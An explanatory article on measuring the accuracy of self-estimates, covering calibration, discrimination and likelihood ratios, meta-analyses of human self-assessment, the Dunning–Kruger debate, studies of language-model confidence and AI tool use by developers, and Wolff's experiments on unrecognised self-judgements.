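# How reliable self-estimates are as evidence of ability and error

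## What a self-estimate is and how its accuracy is measured

A self-estimate is a statement by a person or a system about its own ability, chance of success, quality of work or errors. Examples include a job applicant calling herself a strong programmer, a student saying after an exam that he expects to pass, and a language model attaching "90% sure" to an answer. Employers, teachers, doctors and software developers rely on such statements because asking takes seconds, while a proper test may take days or may not exist.

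Early experimental psychologists asked their subjects how confident they were. Fleming and Lau (2014) quote one of these psychologists, Henmon, in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of ways to study how people monitor their own thinking. Henmon found that confidence and accuracy generally rose together, but still concluded that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". Both can be true, because a person may claim success too often overall and still claim it more often when it is likely.

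### Five kinds of self-estimate

The broadest kind of self-estimate is a statement of general ability, such as "I have a good memory". It doesn't refer to a particular task, so anyone checking it must first choose which tasks count as memory. A narrower kind, which researchers call in-advance confidence, is about a specific task that the person has seen or had described to them but has not tried. After answering, the person can state after-the-fact confidence in the answer, using additional evidence such as how quickly it came or whether a check confirmed it.

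People also rate things they have made, such as an essay, a recording or a program. These ratings usually estimate how good the product is, which has no simple yes-or-no answer. People also report errors, such as a wrong line in a proof or a question they misread. An error report has to identify a particular mistake, and a writer can be fairly sure that a long manuscript contains one without being able to find it.

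In-advance and after-the-fact confidence are easy to confuse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had the models attempt the tasks separately. Some of these models can use hidden reasoning before they reply, so they could have solved a task before predicting whether they would. The researchers therefore set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero. The same problem arises when a person solves a crossword clue in their head before saying they can solve it.

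### Claiming too much

Checking a self-estimate requires a criterion, which is an independent measure of the truth, such as a test score, a grader's mark, or whether a program passes its tests. For example, a person might attempt 100 tasks and predict before each one whether she will succeed or fail. An examiner then marks each attempt.

| Her statement | Solved | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
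| "I will succeed" | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| "I will fail" | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

She claimed 80 successes and had 50. Her overestimation, the amount by which she put her performance above its true level, is 30 tasks in 100. Where people state probabilities, the same quantity is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate:

$$\text{overestimation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

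Here $\hat p_i$ is the stated probability of success on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Overplacement is a different mistake: putting oneself higher relative to other people than one stands. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, compute it as the advantage a person believes she has over someone else, minus the advantage she really has:

$$\text{overplacement} = (E[X_i] - E[X_j]) - (x_i - x_j)$$

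The capital letters stand for the scores she expects for herself and the other person, and the lowercase letters stand for the actual scores. Suppose our solver expects 80 for herself and 90 for a typical rival, but both score 50. Her overestimation is +30, and because she expected to finish 10 behind but tied, her overplacement is −10. Whether she is overconfident depends on which measure is meant. Moore and Healy found this combination of overestimation and negative overplacement on hard quizzes.

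Moore and Healy also distinguish overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. Studies usually ask people how sure they are that they got a question right. Someone who is too sure is both overestimating their performance and overrating the precision of their knowledge, and no analysis can separate the two. Moore and Healy instead had students assign probabilities to all eleven possible scores on a ten-question quiz, so they could detect excessive certainty even in a student who expected a bad score.

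### Calibration

A rating of "4 out of 5" has no truth value outside the experiment that uses it. A probability does, because an observer can count how often the event happens. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the rates at which success occurs:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

A person is well calibrated at 70% if she solves 70% of the tasks that she gives herself a 70% chance of solving. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single one. Failing one task after stating 70% therefore does not show that she is miscalibrated.

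Suppose the solver now says "90%" where she said "I will succeed" and "40%" where she said "I will fail". Her average confidence is still 80%. She succeeds on 56% of the tasks marked 90% and 25% of those marked 40%. The most common summary, expected calibration error, sorts the statements into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between stated confidence and success rate, weighting each gap by the size of its bin. Her expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.30.

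Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a forecaster can push expected calibration error towards zero by always stating the overall success rate. If our solver said "50%" before every task, her calibration would be perfect, but nobody would learn which tasks she was about to fail.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, mixes calibration with something else. Lower is better. The solver scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 of a person who always says 50%. Fleming and Lau give a way of splitting the score that explains this result:

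$$\text{Brier} = O + C - R$$

$O$ is the variance of the outcomes, 0.25 when half the tasks succeed. $C$ is the average squared miscalibration, here about 0.096. $R$, resolution, measures how far the success rate differs between her 90% tasks and her 40% tasks, and is about 0.016. Her estimates therefore carry some information, but their inflation raises the score by more than that information lowers it. An employer who had kept her record could read every "90%" as 56% and every "40%" as 25%, which would reduce $C$ to zero and the score to 0.234, slightly better than the constant 50%. A listener can correct miscalibration if its pattern is known and stable, but cannot make estimates informative if they do not vary with the outcome.

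### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well self-estimates separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. The standard measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one solved task and one failed task at random and bet that the solved one got the higher estimate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of such bets one would win. With ties counted as half:

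$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{solved}} > \hat p_{\text{failed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat p_{\text{solved}} = \hat p_{\text{failed}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The solver's 50 successes and 50 failures can be paired in 2,500 ways. In 45 × 15 = 675 pairs, she said she could do the task she solved but not the one she failed. In 5 × 35 = 175, she said the reverse. The other 1,650 are ties, because she gave the same answer for both tasks. Counting each tie as half gives (675 + 825) / 2,500 = 0.60, which is weak but better than chance. Barkan and colleagues report the same pattern for language models. All the models they tested were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they could not.

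AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it is useful when the reporter's scale is unreliable, but it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes two predictors that are each right 65% of the time, one always stating 65% confidence and the other always 99%. Their AUROC is identical, but anyone who trusts the 99% will skip checks that a 65% would have prompted.

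Fleming and Lau give an opposite example. A woman answers 60% of a general-knowledge quiz correctly, and she states 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 percentage points. But her AUROC is 1, because she rates every correct answer higher than every wrong one.

Discrimination tends to improve with performance, so in comparisons between people, a lower AUROC in a weaker performer need not mean weaker self-monitoring. Someone who guesses throughout a two-choice test, for example, is right half the time by luck, and however well she knows herself, she cannot tell which guesses were lucky. Fleming and Lau favour metacognitive efficiency, which compares the discrimination a person shows with the most that her performance would allow. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available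 for the decision was lost when she judged her confidence.

### How much one statement should move a listener

AUROC describes a whole record. A listener who hears one claim wants to know what to make of that claim, and for this the tool is the likelihood ratio, which doctors use to interpret test results. It is how much more probable a given self-report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a statement about success:

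$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{failure})}$$

To apply a likelihood ratio, one converts the starting probability into odds (probability divided by one minus probability), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability (Deeks and Altman, 2004, *Diagnostic tests 4*).

The solver said "I will succeed" before 90% of her successes and 70% of her failures, a ratio of 1.29. Hearing this prediction raises the probability of success from 50% to 56%. She said "I will fail" before 10% of her successes and 30% of her failures, a ratio of one third, which lowers the probability from 50% to 25%. A listener should therefore adjust more when she predicts failure (25 points) than when she predicts success (6 points). Even though she is overconfident, a manager who could give her other work in place of the 20 tasks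 she said she would fail would be right to do so.

The difference comes from how often she makes each statement. She says "I will succeed" before most of her failures too, so the statement barely changes the probability that she will succeed. She rarely says "I will fail", and she says it three times as often before a failure as before a success. Deeks and Altman's medical example is similar. Only 28% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked at least 40 pack-years (packs a day times years), so a history of heavy smoking misses most cases. But just 1.4% of patients without the disease had smoked that much. The ratio of the two rates is about 20, so a history of heavy smoking raises a 10% probability of disease to 69%.

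Predictions of failure are not generally more reliable than predictions of success. A timid solver who also solves 50 of 100 tasks might predict success only 20 times and be right 15 of those times. Her prediction of success raises the probability that she will succeed from 50% to 75%, while her prediction of failure lowers it only to 44%.

Neither statement from the original solver is close to proof. Her admission has a likelihood ratio of 3 as evidence of failure. In *Likelihood ratios*, Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) class a ratio between 1 and 2 as a minimal shift in probability and one between 2 and 5 as a small shift. Deeks and Altman treat ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence.

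The chance of success after a prediction also depends on how often she succeeds overall. On harder tasks, of which she solves one in ten, the same ratios would raise her chance of success from 10% to 12.5% when she says "I will succeed" and lower it to under 4% when she says "I will fail". This assumes she predicts the same way on harder tasks, which someone would have to check. Parikh and colleagues multiply the ratios of successive diagnostic tests, which works if the tests err independently. Two predictions from the same person are not independent tests, so their ratios can't be combined this way.

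### What correlations and averages leave out

Psychologists often report the correlation between self-ratings and test scores, which would not change if everyone added the same amount to their estimate. If three students score 40, 50 and 60 and estimate 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every student overestimates by 30 points.

With yes-or-no statements, the size of a correlation depends partly on how readily the person says yes, another defect that Fleming and Lau discuss at length. The solver's correlation is 0.25. Because she said yes 80 times and succeeded 50 times, it could not have exceeded 0.5 even if all her predictions of failure had been right. AUROC from yes-or-no answers has a similar ceiling, 0.70 in her case, which is a good reason to collect ratings on a finer scale.

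An average bias leaves out the opposite thing. Here are four people who each solve 50 of 100 tasks:

| Reporter | Claims on solved / failed tasks | Overestimation | AUROC | Success after a claim | Success after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver above | 45 / 35 | 30 | 0.60 | 56% | 25% |
| Claims 80 at random | 40 / 40 | 30 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Claims 80, never disclaims a task she can do | 50 / 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 63% | 0% |
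| Claims 50 at random | 25 / 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

The first three have the same bias, but their statements range from worthless to quite useful. The fourth has no bias, but gives statements no more informative than a coin toss. A single overall estimate ("I will solve about 80") would not distinguish the first three. Fleming and Lau criticise research that compares one self-rating with one score for this reason. They argue that a large gap may come from reluctance to admit a poor performance or from failure to recognise it, and that only task-by-task judgements can show which.

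### When the criterion is wrong

All of these measures assume that the examiner's marks are correct. Suppose the examiner wrongly failed 10 correct solutions, all on tasks the solver had claimed. Correcting the marks brings her total solved to 60 and cuts her overestimation from 30 to 20, so a third of her apparent overconfidence was marking error. Her AUROC rises to 0.65, and 69% of her claims are correct. Marking errors unrelated to her statements would instead push her AUROC towards 0.5 and understate how well she can tell which tasks she solves.

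Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the criteria for correctness that work reasonably well for language models: an exact match to a known answer, a program that passes its tests, or a verified final result in mathematics. They consider how to define "correct" an unsolved problem for open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable. Self-rated essays have the same problem, because the grader's judgment depends partly on taste.

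Even a sound criterion measures how well a self-estimate agrees with the outside world, which is not quite the same as insight into oneself. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who hallucinates a target on a screen and reports with high confidence that she saw it. The experimenter scores this as a confident error, although she described her own experience accurately and only her perception was wrong. The mismatch can be plainer with statements of general ability. A man who calls himself a good driver may mean that he is careful, while the examiner measures his reaction time.

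## How accurately people estimate their own abilities

In most research on self-rated ability, psychologists ask a group of people to rate themselves, measure how well each person performs, and correlate the ratings with the results. A correlation doesn't change if everyone overrates themselves by the same amount, so these studies show how well self-ratings separate stronger performers from weaker ones, but not whether people overrate themselves.

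### The average correlation

*Validity of Self-Evaluation of Ability* (Mabe and West, 1982), an early review, combined 267 correlations between self-evaluations and measures of ability. These came from 55 studies of 12 kinds of ability, including athletic, clerical and managerial skill. The mean correlation was .29 and the standard deviation was .25, so some studies found almost no relation and others a strong one.

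*How Smart Do You Think You Are* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) later did the same for intelligence alone. Its 154 correlations from 41 studies gave an overall estimate of .33, almost the same as the .34 that Mabe and West got from only 12 correlations. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) then averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses and got .29, with all but one of the results between .09 and .39. Ten of the 22 shared some of their samples, so they are not all independent, but another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, gives a similar figure of .32.

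To see what such a correlation is worth, take two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, the chance of winning is:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of .29 gives 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table applies the formula to the average correlations that Zell and Krizan report for different kinds of ability.

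| Ability | Meta-analyses | Mean correlation | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign or second language | 1 | .63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | .33 | 61% |
| Intelligence | 1 | .33 | 61% |
| Sport | 2 | .31 | 60% |
| Job skills | 6 | .26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | .22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | .15 | 55% |
| Reading nonverbal cues | 1 | .09 | 53% |

The figure for language is probably too high. It is based on 60 correlations and about 2,500 people, whereas *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 people and reports a correlation of .47. Language would still be at the top of the table with that figure.

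Freund and Kasten also convert correlations into prediction errors in IQ points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so someone who guesses that everybody has an IQ of 100 will typically be off by 15 points. In one German study, self-estimates correlated .46 with test scores, which means that predictions based on them would typically be off by 13.3 points. At the pooled correlation of .33, the typical error is about 14.2 points, so a manager who asks an applicant how intelligent he is reduces her error by less than one point. Even a correlation of .80, far higher than any average in the table, would leave an error of 9 points.

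The accuracy of doctors' self-estimates matters because medical boards rely on doctors to identify what they need to learn. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies, containing 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and an outside measure, such as an exam, an observed procedure or an audit of patient records. Thirteen comparisons showed little or no relation, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relation. In the worst case, 93 clinicians rated their confidence in giving a knee injection and then injected a model knee, and the more confident clinicians tended to perform worse (a correlation of −.25).

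This tally may reflect much the same relation as an average correlation of about .3, though it sounds bleaker. Many of the studies were small. One involved 24 hospital residents in critical care, and in a study of that size a true correlation of .29 would reach statistical significance little more than a quarter of the time. Counting studies can therefore make a weak relation look like none. The positive results also need some caution. Davis and colleagues count a study of doctors' sensitivity to patients' emotions as positive, yet they also report that the doctors who rated themselves most sensitive diagnosed emotional distress less accurately.

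### What raises accuracy

Zell and Krizan compared the average correlation under different conditions, wherever the older meta-analyses had separated them:

| Condition | Correlation | Contrasting condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a specific skill | .28 | Rating of a general ability | .18 |
| Objective score | .30 | Another person's judgement | .22 |
| Familiar task | .32 | Unfamiliar task | .26 |
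| Simple task | .32 | Complex task | .20 |
| Rating after the task | .29 | Rating before the task | .27 |

Each row is based on two to eight meta-analyses. Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, and the small ones may be.

Specific questions produce more accurate self-estimates because they leave people less freedom in choosing what the question means. A basketball player rating her free-throw shooting has little such freedom, but if she rates her athleticism, she can think of the sports she plays well and forget the others. For intelligence, Freund and Kasten similarly found that self-estimates were more valid when people compared themselves with a clearly specified group, and when they rated numerical ability instead of intelligence as a whole. They suggest that a pupil in the last year of school knows roughly how she compares with her schoolmates,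 but has little idea how she compares with "everybody in your age group".

Asking people about details doesn't always make their self-estimates more accurate. In a study that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 12 residents assessed how they had just handled a patient with dementia. They agreed with their supervisors on six of seven overall ratings but on none of 17 specific actions. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits the idea that knowing how good you are at a narrow skill is different from remembering exactly what you did.

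Self-estimates agree more closely with objective scores than with ratings from supervisors and coaches, partly because supervisors and coaches also make mistakes. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* covers 115 samples and nearly 38,000 people, and reports a correlation of .22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, or .34 after correction for measurement error. Across ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected figures, Zell and Krizan found that correction raised the average correlation from .27 to .35. Measurement error therefore explains some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge, but not most of it.

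The argument that feedback makes self-estimates more accurate rests largely on comparisons between domains. People who speak a foreign language badly find out within minutes, because listeners look puzzled or answer a different question, whereas people who think they can spot liars rarely learn which of their suspicions were right. Zell and Krizan offer this difference as the reason self-estimates were most accurate for language and least accurate for nonverbal skill among the domains they compared. The explanation is plausible, but the two domains also differ in other ways, such as how objectively researchers can score them.

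Direct attempts to improve self-ratings have had modest results. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of students and trainees who rated their own knowledge. The ratings were more closely related to learners' motivation and satisfaction than to what they had learned. Practice in self-assessment and feedback on it strengthened the link between ratings and learning, but that link stayed weaker than the one with motivation. The clinicians who practised knee injections also remained overconfident after a course, although it brought their confidence closer to their skill.

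Doing the task first makes surprisingly little difference to how accurately people rate themselves (.29 against .27), given how much more information they then have. Zell and Krizan attribute this to people judging how a test went partly by what they already believed about themselves. For example, a student who thinks he is bad at mathematics finds a test harder than a confident classmate who gets the same mark. Ratings made after a task can therefore repeat the old belief instead of correcting it.

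### What other people know better

An outsider has no access to a person's thoughts, but may still judge some of her traits more accurately than she can. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, proposed a model in which who judges a trait more accurately depends on its observability (how easily others can see it) and its evaluativeness (how much better it is to be at one end of the scale than the other). Vazire predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others could on traits with low observability, such as anxiety, and less accurately on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence.

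She tested this with 165 people, who rated themselves and were each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then took behavioural tests, including tests of intelligence and creativity, and she checked the ratings against the results. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, but their friends were the best judges of their intellectual traits. All three kinds of rater judged easily visible traits, such as talkativeness, about equally well.

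Self-ratings of evaluative traits such as intelligence were inaccurate because some people rated themselves too high and others too low. In a short account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that close friends often gave higher ratings than people gave themselves, but still rated the more intelligent people above the less intelligent ones. Self-ratings had almost no relation to actual intelligence. Someone using the ratings could therefore have corrected for the friends' inflation, but not for the errors in the self-ratings. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire attributes these errors to strong motives that push different people in different directions.

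Friends are not better judges in general, though. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared ratings with unobtrusive measurements of what people did over four days, and found that close acquaintances predicted everyday behaviour about as well as people predicted their own. Each side often had information the other lacked. An employer should ask a candidate whether she gets nervous before presentations, but without a test, it would be better to ask people who have worked with her how clever she is.

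### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Some researchers argue that errors in self-rating are concentrated among the least able. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested university students on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar. The students then estimated their rank among their peers, and the researchers divided them into quarters by actual score. According to the summary of the logic result in *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022), students in the bottom quarter performed at around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. Students in the top quarter underestimated their rank, though by less.

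Kruger and Dunning argued that doing an intellectual task well and judging the result often take the same knowledge. A writer who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. McIntosh and colleagues call this the dual-burden account, because the same lack of skill makes people perform badly and keeps them from noticing.

Two of the original experiments tested this idea more directly. In one, students graded other students' grammar tests and then rated themselves again. The best students raised their estimates after seeing how their peers had done, but the worst did not lower theirs. In the other, a short lesson in logic led poor performers to judge their earlier answers more accurately and rate themselves lower. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* (2020), which reviews the dispute briefly, treats these experiments as evidence that the effect is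 more than a statistical artefact. However, the lesson may also have shown students that the problems were harder than they had thought, which could lower their self-ratings without making them better at spotting mistakes.

### How the pattern can arise without a difference in insight

Suppose people's self-placements correlate .3 with their true percentile ranks, and have the same spread as those ranks. On average, people place themselves at the 65th percentile. Suppose also that the average placement rises in a straight line with true rank, and that individual guesses scatter equally widely around the line at every level, so that the weakest people have as much insight as the strongest. Then:

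$$\text{average self-placement} = 65 + 0.3 \times (\text{true rank} - 50)$$

| Quarter | True average rank | Average self-placement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 54 | +41 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61 | +24 |
| Third | 62.5 | 69 | +6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76 | −11 |

The bottom quarter greatly overestimates itself and the top quarter slightly underestimates itself, as in Kruger and Dunning's data. The weak correlation pulls all the placements towards a common value, and because that value is high, it is much further from the bottom quarter's actual standing than from the top quarter's. If the average placement were 50, both quarters would be off by 26 points, in opposite directions. In what McIntosh and colleagues call the noise-plus-bias account, people at every level guess badly, and their guesses are too high on average.

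In this example, the bottom quarter's average self-estimate is only the 54th percentile, compared with the 68th on the logic test. If self-estimates had no correlation with scores, it would rise to the 65th. The students' rankings of themselves in logic may therefore have contained almost no information about their scores.

A separate artefact arises when researchers use the same test score both to group people and to calculate their errors. Suppose a student who usually performs at the 30th percentile has a bad day and scores at the 15th. If she reports her usual level, the researchers record an overestimate of 15 percentile points, and her low score also puts her in the bottom quarter. Lucky students produce the reverse error at the top. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people on one set of questions and calculating their errors on another. McIntosh and colleagues note that the effect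 gets smaller in studies that take such precautions.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the ends of the scale also affect errors in self-estimates. A student who scores 2 out of 20 can guess at most 2 points too low but 18 points too high, so even careless errors will produce overestimation on average.

### Tests that separate the explanations

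In a replication, *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) found that none of their measures of self-monitoring skill explained the errors. When they statistically removed either regression to the mean or people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, low scorers' errors were no longer larger than high scorers'. According to Freund and Kasten, Kruger and Dunning replied that some of the asymmetry remains after correcting for unreliable test scores.

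In *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) studied self-estimates outside the laboratory, in settings such as debating tournaments. Poor performers still overestimated themselves, even when the researchers offered money for accurate estimates, so they were probably not just boasting or failing to try. The result is consistent with both accounts, however, because offering money can't improve a guess based on poor information.

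A sharper test plots self-estimates against measured ability and fits a line. If unskilled people have especially poor insight, their estimates should vary more widely around the line than those of skilled people, or the line should bend at the lower end. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) looked for both signs in 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test, and found neither.

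Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) reached a different result in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. They repeated the grammar and logic studies with far larger samples and compared mathematical models of how people might infer their own score. In the best-fitting model, low performers were worse at telling whether an individual answer was right, which supports part of Kruger and Dunning's account.

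McIntosh and colleagues tested each step in the account separately. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles in which they chose which of two pieces completed a pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On another 90, participants also rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated their overall score and rank. Poor performers' confidence ratings contained less information about which answers were right, but their metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for how much information their performance gave them to work with, was no lower than that of good performers. They were also, appropriately, less confident on average. In the researchers' model, almost all of the overestimation came from the low scores themselves.

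Jansen and colleagues' finding is compatible with this, since people who guess more often have less evidence for judging their answers. The disagreement is about whether they also make worse use of the evidence they have, and whether that causes their inflated estimates. On these puzzles, neither was the case. In an earlier study, McIntosh's group found the overestimation pattern even when people pointed at a dot or recalled its position, and there too self-monitoring added little to the explanation.

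The dispute continues in newer work. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on both absolute and relative self-ratings. *Unskilled and unaware* (2024) examines how sure people are of their own estimates and finds that, among low performers, those with less accurate estimates were more sure of them. One would expect the opposite if low performers knew that they were guessing. This is some of the better recent evidence for a lack of awareness, although it doesn't show that the lack of awareness causes the overestimation.

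On balance, the evidence supports the observation that low scorers overestimate themselves most, but gives little support to the idea that a special defect of self-insight causes it. In the worked example, a listener who doesn't know a speaker's true rank can still take a higher self-estimate as evidence of higher ability, though it is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who places herself at the 90th percentile has an expected true rank of 57.5, compared with 42.5 for someone who places himself at the 40th. People often cite the effect as a reason to suspect that a confident speaker is incompetent, which would be a mistake in this example.

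### Skilled developers and AI tools

Skill and experience don't guarantee a good self-estimate when feedback is missing. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of about five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Before starting, the programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. After finishing, they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

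The developers were doing familiar work, answering a specific question, and estimating time, which is an objective criterion. These conditions usually make self-estimates more accurate. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. That may be why their estimate of the speed-up changed by only four percentage points after they finished the work. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts did no better, expecting time savings of nearly 40%.

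The 19% figure is now out of date as a description of AI tools. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from the tools than those in early 2025. A developer who says today that AI makes her faster may well be right, but the first trial shows that she would have much the same impression if it made her slower.

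## How people rate their own voice or handwriting when they do not recognise it

When someone rates herself too highly, an observer can't easily tell whether she believes the rating or wants to impress. Psychologists have tried to find out by having people judge their own voice or handwriting without knowing it is theirs. An experimenter might play a woman six recorded voices and ask what kind of person each speaker seems to be, without telling her that one of the voices is her own. If she describes that speaker in unusually warm terms, she can hardly be boasting, because she thinks she is describing a stranger.

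People make an unrecognised self-judgement when they judge their own voice or handwriting without recognising it. *Unrecognized self-judgments, experiments related to the "Wolff-phenomenon"* (Wippler-De Bruin, 1972) names the effect after Werner Wolff, a German psychologist who began such experiments in the 1920s. Wippler-De Bruin found his results striking and was surprised that so few psychologists knew them. She suspected this was because they were hard to interpret.

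The method can show that a favourable judgement is sincere, but not that it is accurate. Nobody can measure how pleasant a voice really is, so researchers usually judge accuracy by what other listeners think of it.

### Wolff's experiments

Wolff ran his first experiments at Berlin University's psychological institute and wrote his doctoral thesis about them. Keller's history of personality testing, *Person und Form* (2021), describes how Wolff collected his material, often by trickery. The last two rows of the table come from Wolff's later work.

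| Product | How Wolff obtained it | How he disguised it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The subject spoke a sentence into a dictation machine, which cut the sound into a wax cylinder | No deliberate disguise, but the machine distorted the sound |
| Profile | A hidden camera took the picture while the subject looked into a stereoscope | Black ink covered the eyes and cheeks and left mainly the outline |
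| Hands | A film camera took about a dozen pictures while the subject pressed two buttons in a supposed test of reaction time | Ink covered sleeves, watches and buttons |
| Style of storytelling | The subject retold the fairy tale "Jorinde and Joringel" | Others saw only a written record |
| Handwriting | The subject supplied a sample | Others saw it in a mirror |
| Gait | A film camera recorded the subject walking to a chair, picking up a ring and throwing it over a pole | Everyone wore the same clothes and covered their shoes, and Wolff blacked out the faces |

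Wolff then presented each subject with their own sample mixed in with samples from other people. Subjects listened to the voices through horns or headphones and wrote down what character each one expressed. For the profiles, they described each person and said whether he or she seemed likeable. Wolff first covered all but a strip of the face with black paper, then removed the paper and asked whether the impression had changed. He asked the subjects to identify the people in the pictures, most of whom they knew from the institute, only after they had given these judgements.

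The subjects were much worse at recognising their own voice than other people's. This may be because speakers hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull. Recordings leave out this part of the sound, so the recording seems strange to the speaker but not to her friends. Wolff blamed distortion by the dictation machine, but this is a less likely explanation because the machine distorted the other voices too.

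In the Berlin experiments, Wolff found that subjects judged their own samples of every kind with more feeling than other people's. Keller reports that subjects who did not recognise themselves sometimes judged themselves more favourably than they judged strangers, and sometimes more harshly. Later researchers wrote mainly about the favourable judgements. Vazire found a similar mixture when people knowingly rated their own intelligence.

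Wolff also studied how people judge themselves when they know they are doing so. He gave each subject character descriptions of five people, one of which summarised the impression her own voice had made on others, and asked which descriptions fitted her. He put similar questions to one group again two years later. This task measures whether people accept how they come across, rather than how they react to an unfamiliar-sounding recording of themselves.

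Wolff's book *The Expression of Personality* (1943) reports experiments from Germany, Spain and the United States. It also argues that a person's voice, hands, profile and gait all express the same personality. As evidence, Wolff had one group of people describe a set of voices and another match the descriptions to the recordings. The second group matched 77% correctly.

That figure shows that people agree on what a voice sounds like. It provides little evidence about self-judgement, and less about personality than it seems to. Ross Stagner, who reviewed the book, objected that shared cultural stereotypes could produce such agreement. If everyone thinks a deep voice belongs to a forceful man, they will describe and match it accordingly, even when the speaker is timid.

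Stagner also complained that Wolff had not properly established the reliability and validity of his findings, and reviewers noted how small his groups were. The British psychologist Philip Vernon had already criticised such matching experiments because their designers reported only how far the results exceeded chance, not how likely such an excess was to occur by chance. This omission matters most when there are few items, because someone who matches three descriptions to three voices at random will get one right on average but all three right one time in six.

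Many of the Berlin subjects belonged to the institute and knew each other, while others came from neurological and psychiatric clinics. Wolff himself chose which photographs to use, preferring those he thought had the clearest and most characteristic expression. These features make it hard to say how common or how large the effect was, although they do not explain why people would react more strongly to their own samples.

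### Separating self-favouring from generosity

If a woman rates her own handwriting above the rating that others give it, she may simply be a generous rater. If she rates it above her ratings of other people's handwriting, hers may really be more attractive. To rule out both possibilities, one can subtract her general generosity from her apparent advantage:

$$\text{self-bonus} = (r_{\text{own}} - \bar r_{\text{own}}) - (r_{\text{rest}} - \bar r_{\text{rest}})$$

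Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is her rating of her own sample, and $r_{\text{rest}}$ is her average rating of everyone else's. The barred letters are other people's average ratings of the same samples.

Suppose a rater gives her own handwriting 7 out of 10 and other raters give it 5. She gives the remaining samples an average of 6, and other raters give those an average of 5. She rates her own handwriting 2 points higher than other raters do, but she also rates the remaining samples 1 point higher, so her self-bonus is 1 point.

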